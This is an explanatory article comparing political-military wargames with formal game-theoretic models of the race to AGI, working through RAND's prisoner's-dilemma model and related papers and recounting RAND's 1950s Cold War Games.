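# Political-military games and formal models of the AI race

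## What a formal model and a political-military game each do

An AI race is a competition between states or companies to develop advanced artificial intelligence before their rivals do. Most writers on the subject treat the prize as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Such a race has no close precedent, so researchers who want to know how the competitors might behave use formal race models and political-military games in place of direct evidence. A formal race model is a mathematical description of a race that specifies the players, their choices and their payoffs, which the modeler uses to derive what rational players would do. In a political-military game, also called a crisis game, people play governments or other actors in an invented crisis and choose political and military moves.

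Political-military games long predate concern about AI. Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, traced them to Germany in the early 1930s, where the military academy held large joint games each year for officers, politicians and businessmen, and to Japan in the summer of 1941, where planners gamed the coming attack on the United States.

### Game theory and gaming

Game theory and gaming are different methods, despite the shared word. Game theory is a branch of mathematics in which an analyst lists the players and their possible strategies, assigns payoffs to every combination of strategies, and calculates which ones a rational player would choose, without anyone playing the game. In gaming, people take roles and make decisions while someone keeps a record, and the exercise may involve no calculation.

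*Games and Simulations* (Dalkey, 1964) gives a small example of a mathematical model. The paper comes from the RAND Corporation, the research institute that did much of the early American work on nuclear strategy. In the model, two nuclear powers, Blue and Red, are at war. Each can aim mainly at the other's weapons or mainly at the other's cities and industry, and neither can destroy enough enemy weapons to protect itself.

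| | Red attacks weapons | Red attacks cities |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue attacks weapons** | Roughly even | Catastrophe for Blue, Red fairly well placed |
| **Blue attacks cities** | Blue fairly well placed, catastrophe for Red | Catastrophe for both |

If Red attacks weapons, Blue does better by attacking cities. If Red attacks cities, Blue faces catastrophe either way and loses nothing by attacking cities too. Red can reason the same way, so both attack cities and both perish. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The game is closely related to the prisoner's dilemma.

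Dalkey then changed two assumptions in the model. He made each side's concern about further losses grow as the damage nears a catastrophic level, and he let each side divide its forces between the two kinds of target. Together, these changes reverse the conclusion. His symmetrical example now has an equilibrium in which each side allocates 0.375 of its force to enemy weapons and neither suffers catastrophic damage. Dalkey thought his payoff function was probably a vast oversimplification of national aims, and he regarded conclusions from game theory as hypotheses that needed further testing.

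The organizers of a political game of the same war would put several people in a room as Blue's leaders and several more in another room as Red's, describe the crisis, and see what each group decided to protect, without first putting numbers in the boxes. According to Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) define wargames in general by four features: human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules that limit them, and outcomes that depend on what they do. Under this definition, a computer simulation is not a wargame because it has no human players, and a wargame does not have to be about war.

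Political gaming grew up, surprisingly, at RAND, which had put a large effort into game theory. Dalkey recalled that the theory had seemed ideal for military problems because in a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it yielded a strategy so safe that a player could announce it beforehand without expecting to do worse. But games with interesting military content proved too hard to solve, and nuclear war is not zero-sum, because both sides can lose disastrously. RAND's social scientists objected instead to how their mathematician colleagues had turned politics into quantities in a Cold War game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts from the archives how they rejected that game and built a rival version that relied on the players' judgment. When *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) appeared, they had been developing the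 procedure for five years. Bloomfield, who ran similar games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that RAND's gamers gave up scoring political and economic factors quite early because they concluded that the scores oversimplified the world and confused their assessment of strategy.

### How a free-form game runs

This work led to the free-form game, in which players may propose any action and a referee decides what happens as a result. *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985) gives the fullest practical description. Jones had been designing and running such games at RAND since the mid-1950s.

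The organizers begin by writing a scenario. Jones recommended setting it between six months and two years ahead, so that a new problem could have arisen but the players' knowledge would still apply. The problem should have at least two apparent solutions, preferably all with drawbacks and risks. Players nearly always object that they would never have let matters reach this point, which gamers call "fighting the scenario". Jones asked them to save the objection until after the game.

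Each team then goes to its own room with the scenario and a book of facts about the forces and agencies it can use. Three or four people are enough for a team; with twenty or more, some hardly contribute. They deliberate in secret for three or four hours while game time is paused. They write their move as a set of orders to the agencies they control, messages to other governments, and instructions for contingencies ("if they mobilize, we do the following").

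The papers go to the control team, which later gamers also call the white cell or the facilitators. Its members play every country and organization that has no team of its own. They also adjudicate, which means deciding what happens as a result of the moves. In a free-form game they do this by judgment. The outcome they choose has to be plausible but need not be the most likely one, and Jones advised against dice because a random result could take the game away from the problem under study. A team may order its forces to attack, but only the control team can decide whether the attack succeeded, and it may not give orders to that team's forces. Jones treated this division of powers as close to sacred. Control then moves the clock forward by minutes, hours or days and writes a new description of the situation for each team, containing only what that government would plausibly know.

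A typical game has only three or four such cycles, too few to represent bargaining easily. A team that wants to negotiate usually states the most it hopes for and the least it would accept, and the control team decides whether it succeeds. Some designers have let the players meet instead. At Endicott House in 1958, Bloomfield and his colleagues ran a three-day game with ten teams about a coup in Poland, in which players acting as foreign ministers went in and out of one another's offices faster than real diplomats could.

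After the game, everyone meets to discuss it. The game director summarizes the moves, the team leaders explain what they thought was happening and why they acted as they did, and the group considers which parts of the experience apply to the real problem and which were artifacts of the game. A colleague of Jones's saw one purpose of the session as "therapy", since the players have spent days being frustrated by people in another room. Bloomfield thought the discussion was perhaps the most valuable part of the exercise. He had teams write down their goals and expectations before play began so that they could later compare them with what happened.

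### Rigid games and tabletop exercises

In a rigid game the designers fix the permitted moves and the scoring in advance. Suppose a submarine fires a torpedo that has an 80 percent chance of hitting a destroyer. The umpire of a rigid game consults the table, rolls the dice and accepts the result, even if it is a miss. In a free-form game the umpire may rule it a hit because the captain maneuvered well. Many games mix the two, using tables for combat and the umpire's judgment for politics.

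*Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) describes a characteristic weakness of each kind of game. Critics call free-form games unscientific because nobody can replicate them. Rigid games are easier to repeat, but players normally cannot explore a possibility that the designers left out. A rigid game therefore falls somewhere between a free-form game and a formal model, since people make the choices but the designers set the options.

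A tabletop exercise is a short game, usually lasting hours, in which players discuss and make decisions around a table. In emergency planning, the term often means a guided conversation in which a facilitator presents a scenario and asks participants who would do what. This would not count as a wargame under NATO's handbook, which requires that players make decisions, meet friction from the game's mechanics, and get feedback on the results. Other tabletop exercises have opposing teams, several rounds and full adjudication, and are free-form games played in an afternoon. The difference affects what an exercise can provide as evidence, because participants who only say what a government should do don't have to deal with the response.

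### What each method can establish

A formal model shows what follows from stated assumptions. If the derivation is valid, anyone who accepts the assumptions must accept the conclusion, whatever happens in a game. The derivation cannot establish that the assumptions are true or that the list of options is complete, though a game may show that an assumption is wrong or an option is missing.

The classic argument that games can reveal options an analyst has missed comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, in a 1987 essay that Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes at length. Schelling granted that games motivate people and let them try out policies they aren't ready to propose seriously, but he thought ordinary analysis could in principle do as much. He made one exception, which he called an impossibility theorem. However rigorous or imaginative, a person cannot "draw up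 a list of the things that would never occur to him". In a game, an opponent with different ideas can think of one of those things. Modelers of military campaigns, as Tecott describes their work, specify the range of decisions each side might plausibly make, attach probabilities and run the model thousands of times. No run will contain a decision from outside that range.

In an example from Bloomfield, some MIT students playing a game in 1958 anticipated the revolt of French settlers and soldiers in Algeria. The umpires doubted that the move was plausible, and then it happened. The students had found an option that more experienced people were inclined to dismiss, and a stricter control team would have disallowed it.

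A game can turn up an option that the model left out, or evidence that the model's assumptions about behavior are wrong. The second kind of discovery requires more trust in the game. Analysts can examine a new option on its merits and add it to the model, and it hardly matters who thought of it or how artificial the setting was. But if a model assumes that governments will race and the players hold back, the modeler may have misjudged governments, or the players may be unlike them.

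An advantage of formal modeling is that writing down a model forces its author to state what matters and what does not, as Conversable Economist points out. Critics can then dispute each item. In a free-form game, the corresponding assumptions are spread across the scenario, the briefing papers and the control team's rulings, and some are never written down.

### Three questions to put to every game

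The behavior in a game can come from its rules and scenario rather than from its players. If a game about AI opens with a rival weeks from success and gives the teams no way to talk to each other, the scenario largely determines that every team will race. Benjamin Harris, of MIT's Wargaming Working Group, calls the setting "structured-unstructured" because the design conditions the kinds of moves players can make, while discussion within each team is free. Designers' views can also enter through adjudication. Tecott warns that adjudicators work in haste and out of sight, have their own teaching or research aims, and sometimes push a game in the direction they want. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese umpires set aside some results that the rules had produced, always in Japan's favor, and their commanders came away too confident. The number of moves may also matter. Jones suspected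 that a team with only one move would choose differently from one that expected to face the consequences.

A single game cannot show whether other players would do the same thing. Jones acknowledged that repeating the game does not straightforwardly solve this, because the same players will have learned from the first round and different players bring different knowledge and habits. He still thought it useful to count how often a development recurred across a series of games with fresh players. Researchers can also run two versions of a game that differ in only one respect, as in a controlled experiment, though this takes a great deal of expert time. Recurrence also has to be interpreted alongside the rules, because if twenty groups do the same thing under one scenario, the scenario itself may be the cause.

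*Would real decision-makers do the same?* Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue that wargames come closer to real decisions than surveys do, partly because experienced players resemble actual officials and have to deal with the results of their choices. Jones saw some support for this at RAND, where teams playing military advisers gave advice much like that of the real Joint Chiefs of Staff, even when other teams had the same information. Bloomfield once cast a fiercely anti-American foreign student as US Secretary of State and watched him grow responsible under pressure, which suggests that a role can outweigh a player's own opinions. Bloomfield was far less sure that Americans could reproduce the thinking of governments shaped by other cultures. Tecott thinks it is a leap to suppose that players would think as leaders would when the real decision would involve the deaths of millions. *Simulation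 of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) compared decisions in three RAND games with those in real crises. Jones concluded that findings from free-form games are only suggestive until someone checks them against knowledge of the real problem.

A modeler has to answer the same questions. By design, all of a formal model's behavior comes from its rules, and it gives the same result every time. Its value as a forecast therefore depends on whether real governments and companies resemble its rational players, and the derivation provides no evidence about whether they do.

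## A formal model of the race to AGI, worked through

The RAND Corporation now studies AGI as it once studied nuclear war, with both games and models. Its games, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), put participants into an imagined AGI crisis. Its model, presented in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), is small enough to work through by hand. It is meant to show when two countries such as the United States and China would both rush to build AGI, and when they might both hold back. The paper calls the model "mathematically neutral" because it doesn't assume how large the benefits and dangers of AGI are, so readers can put in their own estimates.

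### The players and their payoffs

Each of two countries chooses between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time, and neither knows the other's choice. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. Their payoffs depend on four quantities:

- **A** is the value of being first. It includes the benefits of developing AGI and of putting it to use, discounted for time and uncertainty.
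- **B** is the value of coming second and adopting the AGI that the other country developed. The difference A − B is the first-mover advantage.
- **c** is the expected harm from hurried development, such as new weapons of mass destruction, an AGI that nobody controls, or a war between great powers. Both countries pay all of it if either one accelerates.
- **x** is the chance that a country at the baseline pace gets to AGI first when its rival accelerates. It lies between 0 and 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.

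A country's expected payoff is the average of what it would get by coming first and by coming second, weighted by the probability of each. The table gives Country 1's expected payoffs. Country 2's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Country 1's choice | If Country 2 holds back | If Country 2 speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline pace** | (A + B)/2 | B + x(A − B) − c |
| **Accelerated pace** | A − x(A − B) − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

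Suppose Country 2 stays at the baseline pace. Country 1 gets (A + B)/2 if it does the same, and A − x(A − B) − c if it accelerates. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

The first part is the gain from pulling ahead, which is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by how much better winning is than losing. Country 1 is better off accelerating if this gain exceeds c.

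If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets B + x(A − B) − c at the baseline pace and (A + B)/2 − c if it accelerates too. The c cancels, so the gain from accelerating is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive whenever first place is worth more than second.

So a country always does better by accelerating against a rival that accelerates. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c, it also does better by accelerating against a rival that holds back, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If that quantity is smaller than c, the race is a coordination game.

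### Two races with the same prize

Let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, in arbitrary units. The threshold is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. A cost of 10 is below it and a cost of 25 is above it.

| Country 1, Country 2 | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, baseline | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Baseline, accelerated | 34, 66 | 19, 51 |
| Accelerated, baseline | 66, 34 | 51, 19 |
| Accelerated, accelerated | 50, 50 | 35, 35 |

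When c = 10, if Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 66 by accelerating and 60 by holding back. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 50 by accelerating and 34 by holding back. Country 2 faces the same payoffs, so mutual acceleration is the only Nash equilibrium. Each country gets 50, although each would have had 60 if both had held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each country would gain 6 by breaking it if the other kept it. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stayed silent.

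When c = 25, a country that accelerates against a restrained rival lowers its payoff from 60 to 51, so mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also one, since a country that slowed down alone would lower its payoff from 35 to 19. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to.

A country gets a higher expected payoff from holding back than from racing if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is above 16/c. That threshold is 64 percent for c = 25 and 16 percent for c = 100. A worse catastrophe therefore lowers the level of trust that the countries need to avoid racing, though it doesn't remove the racing equilibrium.

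Abraham and colleagues summarize their result as a comparison between the first-mover advantage and the risks of acceleration, but the actual condition is less favorable to racing because only part of the advantage counts. In the example, mutual restraint is stable even though the first-mover advantage of 80 is more than three times the cost of 25. Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning only from 50 to 70 percent, so only a fifth of the advantage, or 16, counts. Even if accelerating against a restrained rival guaranteed victory, only half would count.

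The condition also shows what a government could try to change besides the danger itself. Raising B from 20 to 60, for example by credibly promising to share the benefits of AGI with the loser, cuts the threshold to 8, which makes a race with c = 10 a coordination game. Raising x to 0.4, so that accelerating buys less of a lead, has the same effect.

### Why a racing rival always draws a racing reply

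In this model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, however bad the catastrophe would be. This is partly because of the value of winning and partly because of how Abraham and colleagues treat the cost, c. They subtract all of c from both countries' payoffs if either one accelerates, even if the other reaches AGI first at the baseline pace. So the second country to accelerate adds nothing to the danger, and a careful country can't reduce it by winning.

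They acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. Suppose one accelerating country lowers each country's payoff by 25 and two lower it by 45, with the other numbers as before. Against an accelerating rival, a country now gets 15 by accelerating and 19 by holding back. Against a restrained rival, it gets 51 by accelerating and 60 by holding back. Restraint is better in both cases, so the racing equilibrium disappears.

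The same can happen if the danger depends on who wins. Suppose the harm occurs only if the country that reaches AGI first has accelerated. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates then has a 30 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe by winning. With the original A, B and x, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the harm is below about 23 and a coordination game if it is between about 23 and 53. Above 53, holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does.

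The original assumption is defensible if hurried development causes harm through accidents, theft or tension between the countries before anyone has won, because the careful country then suffers too, whoever finishes first. But Abraham and colleagues define c as a cost that arises when AGI arrives, and for an AGI that escapes control it seems more natural to look at how carefully its own developer worked. *To regulate or not* (2019), an evolutionary race model, assigns the risk only to developers who ignore safety.

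### Choosing again each round

In the second half of their report, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose a pace in each round until AGI arrives. If AGI does not arrive in a round, which happens with probability p, the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress. Each gets C if both stay at the baseline pace and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E.

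In the simpler variant, each country commits to one pace for the whole race. Its total expected payoff is its payoff from the one-shot game plus p/(1 − p) times its interim return. The factor p/(1 − p) is the average number of rounds before AGI arrives, which is 9 if p = 0.9 and 1 if p = 0.5. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < [p/(1 − p)] × (C − F).

With c = 10, the left side is 6. If p = 0.9, restraint is stable as long as a country earns at least 0.67 more per round when both hold back than it would by accelerating alone. Because the wait is long, even a small difference in interim returns matters. The difference may not favor restraint, though, because a country that accelerates may have better products to sell in the meantime. If accelerating alone brings higher returns, a long wait makes restraint less stable. With c = 25 and p = 0.9, an extra return of just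 over 1 per round from accelerating alone makes mutual restraint unstable, even though the one-shot game was a coordination game.

In the other variant, the countries can respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues analyze a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. To isolate the effect of the threat, we can set all the interim returns to zero and keep c = 10, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is then worth 60. If p = 0.9, a country that breaks the agreement has a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives in that round, while it has the advantage and an expected payoff of 66, and a 90 percent chance of ending up in a mutual race worth 50. Its average payoff is 51.6, which is less than 60, so neither country gains by cheating.

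The threat fails if p is below 0.375, because AGI is then too likely to arrive before the rival can react. This suggests that agreements would be hardest to keep when AGI seems close. Abraham and colleagues hold p constant, but they concede that accumulating knowledge could make AGI more likely with each round. They also note that a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times has only one equilibrium, in which both countries accelerate in every round. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both countries cheat. That leaves no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If both countries could foresee a final period in which threats no longer worked, their cooperation might collapse well before then for a similar reason.

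All of this requires each country to detect the other's acceleration in time to respond. Abraham and colleagues therefore strongly emphasize verification, meaning ways for governments to check each other's AI development. In the coordination game, verification would also give each side the confidence it needs to hold back.

### What the model leaves out

Abraham and colleagues list a dozen or so assumptions that later work could change. One is that states direct their firms. Each country is modeled as a single actor that sets the pace of development and can always speed it up by moving resources away from risk reduction. The model therefore leaves out governments that want to slow down but cannot control their companies, and companies that want to slow down against their government's wishes.

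The two countries are also symmetric. They are equally likely to win if they move at the same speed, they get the same benefits from winning, and neither is better protected from a catastrophe. Both have complete information about the payoffs, risks and probabilities, and they draw the same conclusions from it.

This last assumption, of shared perceptions, is important. Suppose one government puts c at 10 and the other puts it at 25, and each knows the other's estimate. The first will accelerate whatever the other does. The second would much prefer that both hold back, but its best reply to an accelerating rival is to accelerate too, which by its own estimate leaves it with 35 instead of 60. Convincing only one government of the danger is therefore not enough, which is why Abraham and colleagues call for common knowledge of the risks.

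The model assumes that AGI is certain to arrive and that finishing first is worth more than finishing second. If a country could do better by letting its rival pay for development and then copying the result, A − B would be negative and the incentive to accelerate would vanish. The model also combines the benefits of developing AGI with those of adopting it widely. Yet the paper notes evidence that the United States may be concentrating on the most advanced models and China on widespread use, in which case the two countries may not be in the same race.

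The countries choose only their pace. They can't sabotage each other's laboratories, merge their projects, or offer concessions on trade or Taiwan in return for a slowdown. Abraham and colleagues discuss verification and international agreements as remedies, but the model doesn't include them.

### How other modelers reach other conclusions

Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which appeared in a journal in 2016. In its model, any number of teams compete, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The more hostile the teams are, the less each values a rival's success.

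This example assumes that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster and that capability varies over the same range as safety. According to the model's formulas, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and 80 percent for five such teams. If two teams know both capabilities, the risk is two-thirds, because a leader with a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead.

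Information can do harm in this model and still help when governments verify what others are doing. The teams in the model choose only once and learn about capabilities, while Abraham and colleagues want governments to observe each other's choices and respond to them.

A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), gives the players a more hostile option, sabotage. It also begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repetition can restore cooperation. Conditions for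 cooperation appear in Root's model only when it includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is much more hopeful, concluding that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. It models two states competing to develop artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be larger than 1. A racing state is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state that wins causes no catastrophe.

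Consider two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the lower of the two levels of uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot. Their formulas then give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, C | What is stable | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race | Preemption |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race, or both pause | Trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |

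With the higher uncertainty, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing no longer improves a state's chances as much. A fourth outcome, Subversion, is possible when one state is well ahead. If C = 2 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both states move at the same pace, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because cutting corners is the laggard's only realistic chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues could not have found this outcome with two identical countries.

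In the top range of C, a state should pause even if its rival is racing, which is never the case in the RAND model. The results differ mainly because this model assumes that the risk depends on the winner's safety level, so a pausing state can avert a catastrophe by winning.

However, the model's "moratorium" is closer to a race between two very careful developers than to a ban. If both states pause, one of them still wins and superintelligence still arrives, with no risk at all. Someone who thinks that a real pause would mean no superintelligence for decades, or that no amount of care would make superintelligence completely safe, has reason to reject those payoffs.

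Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the new AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but weaker evidence that any government thinks the harm from a catastrophe would be several times the benefit of victory. Two of the paper's seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for superintelligence to be prohibited until it is safe and has public support.

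Other recent work is just as divided. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is, because the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

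Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh suggest how both conclusions could hold under different conditions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. When risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint, or "pacing", is not. When risk is intermediate, both are equilibria, as in the RAND coordination game. When risk is high, racing stops being an equilibrium, which cannot happen in the RAND model. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest systems for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

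The other paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each firm may suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If both firms would stop immediately when they could rely on each other, the outcome depends on their trust, meaning how confident each is that its rival is not a crazy type. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring does not always help, because at intermediate trust it can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. The initial level of trust is an input to the model, like A, B, c and x in RAND's model.

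## RAND's political games of the 1950s and the reluctance to use nuclear weapons

In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematicians disagreed with its social scientists, who were led by Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, over whether anyone could put numbers on world politics. Each group had its own game, and both called theirs the Cold War Game. John Emery, a political scientist who worked through RAND's archives, reports in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* that players of the mathematicians' game started nuclear wars more than once, while players of the social scientists' game never did.

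Dalkey's simplest model of a nuclear war ends with both sides attacking cities and being destroyed. If people playing governments regularly hold back, the games show something that such a model leaves out. But this follows only if the restraint comes from the players, and the design of these games could have produced much of it.

### The mathematicians' Cold War Game

Olaf Helmer, Alexander Mood and J. O'Connell wanted to use games to test real strategies. Mood argued in 1954 that new mathematics had made it possible to solve problems by war gaming that people had thought only expert judgment could solve. Helmer would let political experts help set up the model and supply its data, but he did not want them using their intuition during play. He compared the player to "something like an analogue computer", which takes in stimuli from an artificial environment and produces strategic decisions.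 Their colleague Robert Specht was less confident, because he saw that a realistic game soon becomes too complicated to repeat, and that simplifying it enough to repeat makes it unrealistic.

The finished game took two weeks. Its players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. They traded, formed alliances, acquired bases, used underground organizations to start strikes or overthrow governments, and fought conventional or atomic wars. It was a rigid game, meaning that fixed rules governed all these actions.

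The players readily chose nuclear war. According to a RAND committee's minutes from May 1954, one early game opened with the United States and the Soviet Union dropping hydrogen bombs on each other, after which a third player, in charge of a "synthetic Middle East", occupied both countries. The final round of the two-week game covered about two years of game time and ended in atomic war.

The table of hydrogen-bomb effects may be part of the explanation. A target lost 50 percent of its capital, 30 percent of its population and 30 percent of its forces if the attacker had not been attacked that year and the target had not been attacked the year before. Otherwise, it lost 30, 15 and 15 percent. (A third line, with losses of 60, 40 and 30 percent, applied in all cases.) Under the first two lines, a country that struck first cut the capital it would lose to retaliation that year from 50 to 30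 percent and halved its other losses. A player trying to win therefore had a reason to strike early, even if he was not callous.

### The social scientists' reply

RAND's social scientists, who had taken no part in preparing this game, attacked its politics as unrealistic. The one political scientist among the players complained that it allowed no real political action. Helmer answered that the players had threatened, bribed and subverted one another throughout, and that realism in detail had been "neither aimed for nor claimed". His critics also thought he had only moved judgment into the definition of the variables, where players could not challenge it, rather than removing it from the game.

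Goldhamer set out the alternative in a 1954 internal paper, *Toward a Cold War Game*, and developed it with Speier, Joseph Goldsen and Victor Hunt. The players would be specialists on the country whose leaders they played, and could propose anything those leaders had the authority and the means to do. They submitted each move to the referees in writing, with a date and a note of who was to know about it. The referees could ask for the player's reasons, reject the move as infeasible, or leak it to another team in partial or distorted form. They could also replay an earlier move with different consequences.

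A separate group, the Committee on Nature, supplied events that no government controls, such as a famine, the death of a leader or a new technology. Goldhamer thought that without this group the game would represent only what governments set out to do.

The division ran four rounds of its game, starting in February 1955. The first two lasted a few days each and served mainly to test the procedure. The third ran for four weeks in the summer of 1955, and a dozen RAND staff members spent about half their time on it. For the fourth, in April 1956, thirteen people, including three senior Foreign Service officers, worked almost full time for a month. Teams of three played the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. Speier refereed with his colleague Andrew Marshall and an official from the State Department's training institute. Players with technical questions could consult economists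 and physicists, including Herman Kahn, who later became famous for his writing on nuclear war.

RAND's games at first started from the world as it stood at the time, whereas most later political games opened with a prepared crisis. The players found that real news kept intruding, so later rounds began in the near future.

The moves that followed were mostly diplomatic. At one point the Soviet team modernized its forces while pursuing a "peaceful" foreign policy. The European players then refused to spend heavily on defense until someone convinced them that NATO's weapons and tactics would make sense in a future war. The players also became more aware of how many people an atomic war in Europe would kill. French commitments shifted constantly and exasperated the American team, much as they did in reality. The discussions among the allies produced an analysis of the conditions under which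 the United States might share nuclear weapons with its European allies, which participants judged especially useful.

### What Goldhamer and Speier claimed

In their observations, published in 1959, Goldhamer and Speier discussed three benefits of political games, and forecasting was not among them. Players learned from the games, a strategy could be tried before it was used in the real world, and the games revealed problems for research.

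The instructions nevertheless required players to make predictions of a kind. Each team was supposed to act as its government would, except that the American team could pursue any strategy it thought best, regardless of what voters or the current administration might have said about it. An American strategist can learn from such a game how informed colleagues expect Moscow to respond, but the accuracy of those expectations depends on the colleagues' judgment, which the game does not test.

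Trying out strategies was the most ambitious of the three claims, and it went beyond what Goldhamer had promised. In 1954, he wrote that he was not proposing a game that could test Cold War strategies quickly and effectively. He wanted a slow game that made players defend their intuitions, because he expected the discussion to produce the most useful results. In 1959, he and Speier particularly stressed the insight that players gained into "the moral and intellectual difficulties under which foreign policy decisions are made". They credited this partly to how seriously their players had taken their roles, so they did not assume that every group would gain the same insight from the procedure.

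The political game did not displace the mathematical approach at RAND. The mathematicians' work led toward games played with computers, and the social scientists stayed on the margins of the organization. Their game gained its following outside RAND. The State Department looked into using it for training, and W. P. Davison, on leave from RAND, directed a version at MIT that Bloomfield learned of.

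### Emery's case for moral restraint

Emery notes that the two Cold War Games came from the same institution at about the same time. He reasons that if self-interest or fear of retaliation were enough to keep players from using nuclear weapons, they should have held back in both games, but they did so only in the realistic one. He concludes that realism engaged the players' emotions, and through them a moral sense that the abstract game did not engage, so they made moral choices without using moral language. He takes from Hume the idea that moral judgment depends on sympathy, and from Aristotle the idea that it means weighing particular cases instead of deducing answers from rules.

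Davison wrote in 1958 that players in RAND's political games acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility" and sometimes found the game exhausting. People who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom, and had criticized Western leaders as timid, were usually just as cautious once they had to make the decisions. They also judged real foreign policy differently afterward.

This is good evidence that the game made its players cautious, but much weaker evidence about why. Emery acknowledges that the surviving records of both games contain no explicit moral argument, and that restraint by itself could just as plausibly have come from self-interest as from ethics. His case therefore depends on the contrast between the two games, which differed in much more than realism.

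| | Mathematicians' game | Social scientists' game |
|---|---|---|
| **Players' roles** | Jointly ran nineteen countries | Specialists acting as the leaders of particular governments |
| **Permitted moves** | A fixed set | Anything the referees judged feasible |
| **Information** | Players could see one another's boards | Secret moves, which referees could leak |
| **Effects of a nuclear attack** | Fixed percentages | No fixed rule |
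| **Nuclear war** | At least twice | Never |

Any of these differences could have affected the outcome. The instructions to the social scientists' teams may have mattered as much as the realism. No government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so a specialist told to act as the Soviet Union really would have found a nuclear attack hard to justify. The game also began in peacetime, and when the Soviet team avoided provocation, the American team had little reason to consider using nuclear weapons.

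The evidence about the mathematicians is even weaker. Emery acknowledges that their players may never have taken the game seriously, or may have been deliberately testing its limits. RAND recorded the entire two-week game but has no machine that can play the recordings.

Some of Emery's own details also fit poorly with moral aversion. The product the social scientists' players valued was a study of how to spread nuclear weapons to more countries. After a later game at MIT, a graduate student who had played the United States exclaimed that for the first time in his life he sympathized with John Foster Dulles. Dulles was the Secretary of State associated with "massive retaliation", the threat to answer aggression with an all-out nuclear attack. The student had learned how the job constrains whoever holds it, which supports Davison's point about responsibility but hardly suggests revulsion at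 the weapons.

### RAND games in which the players escalated

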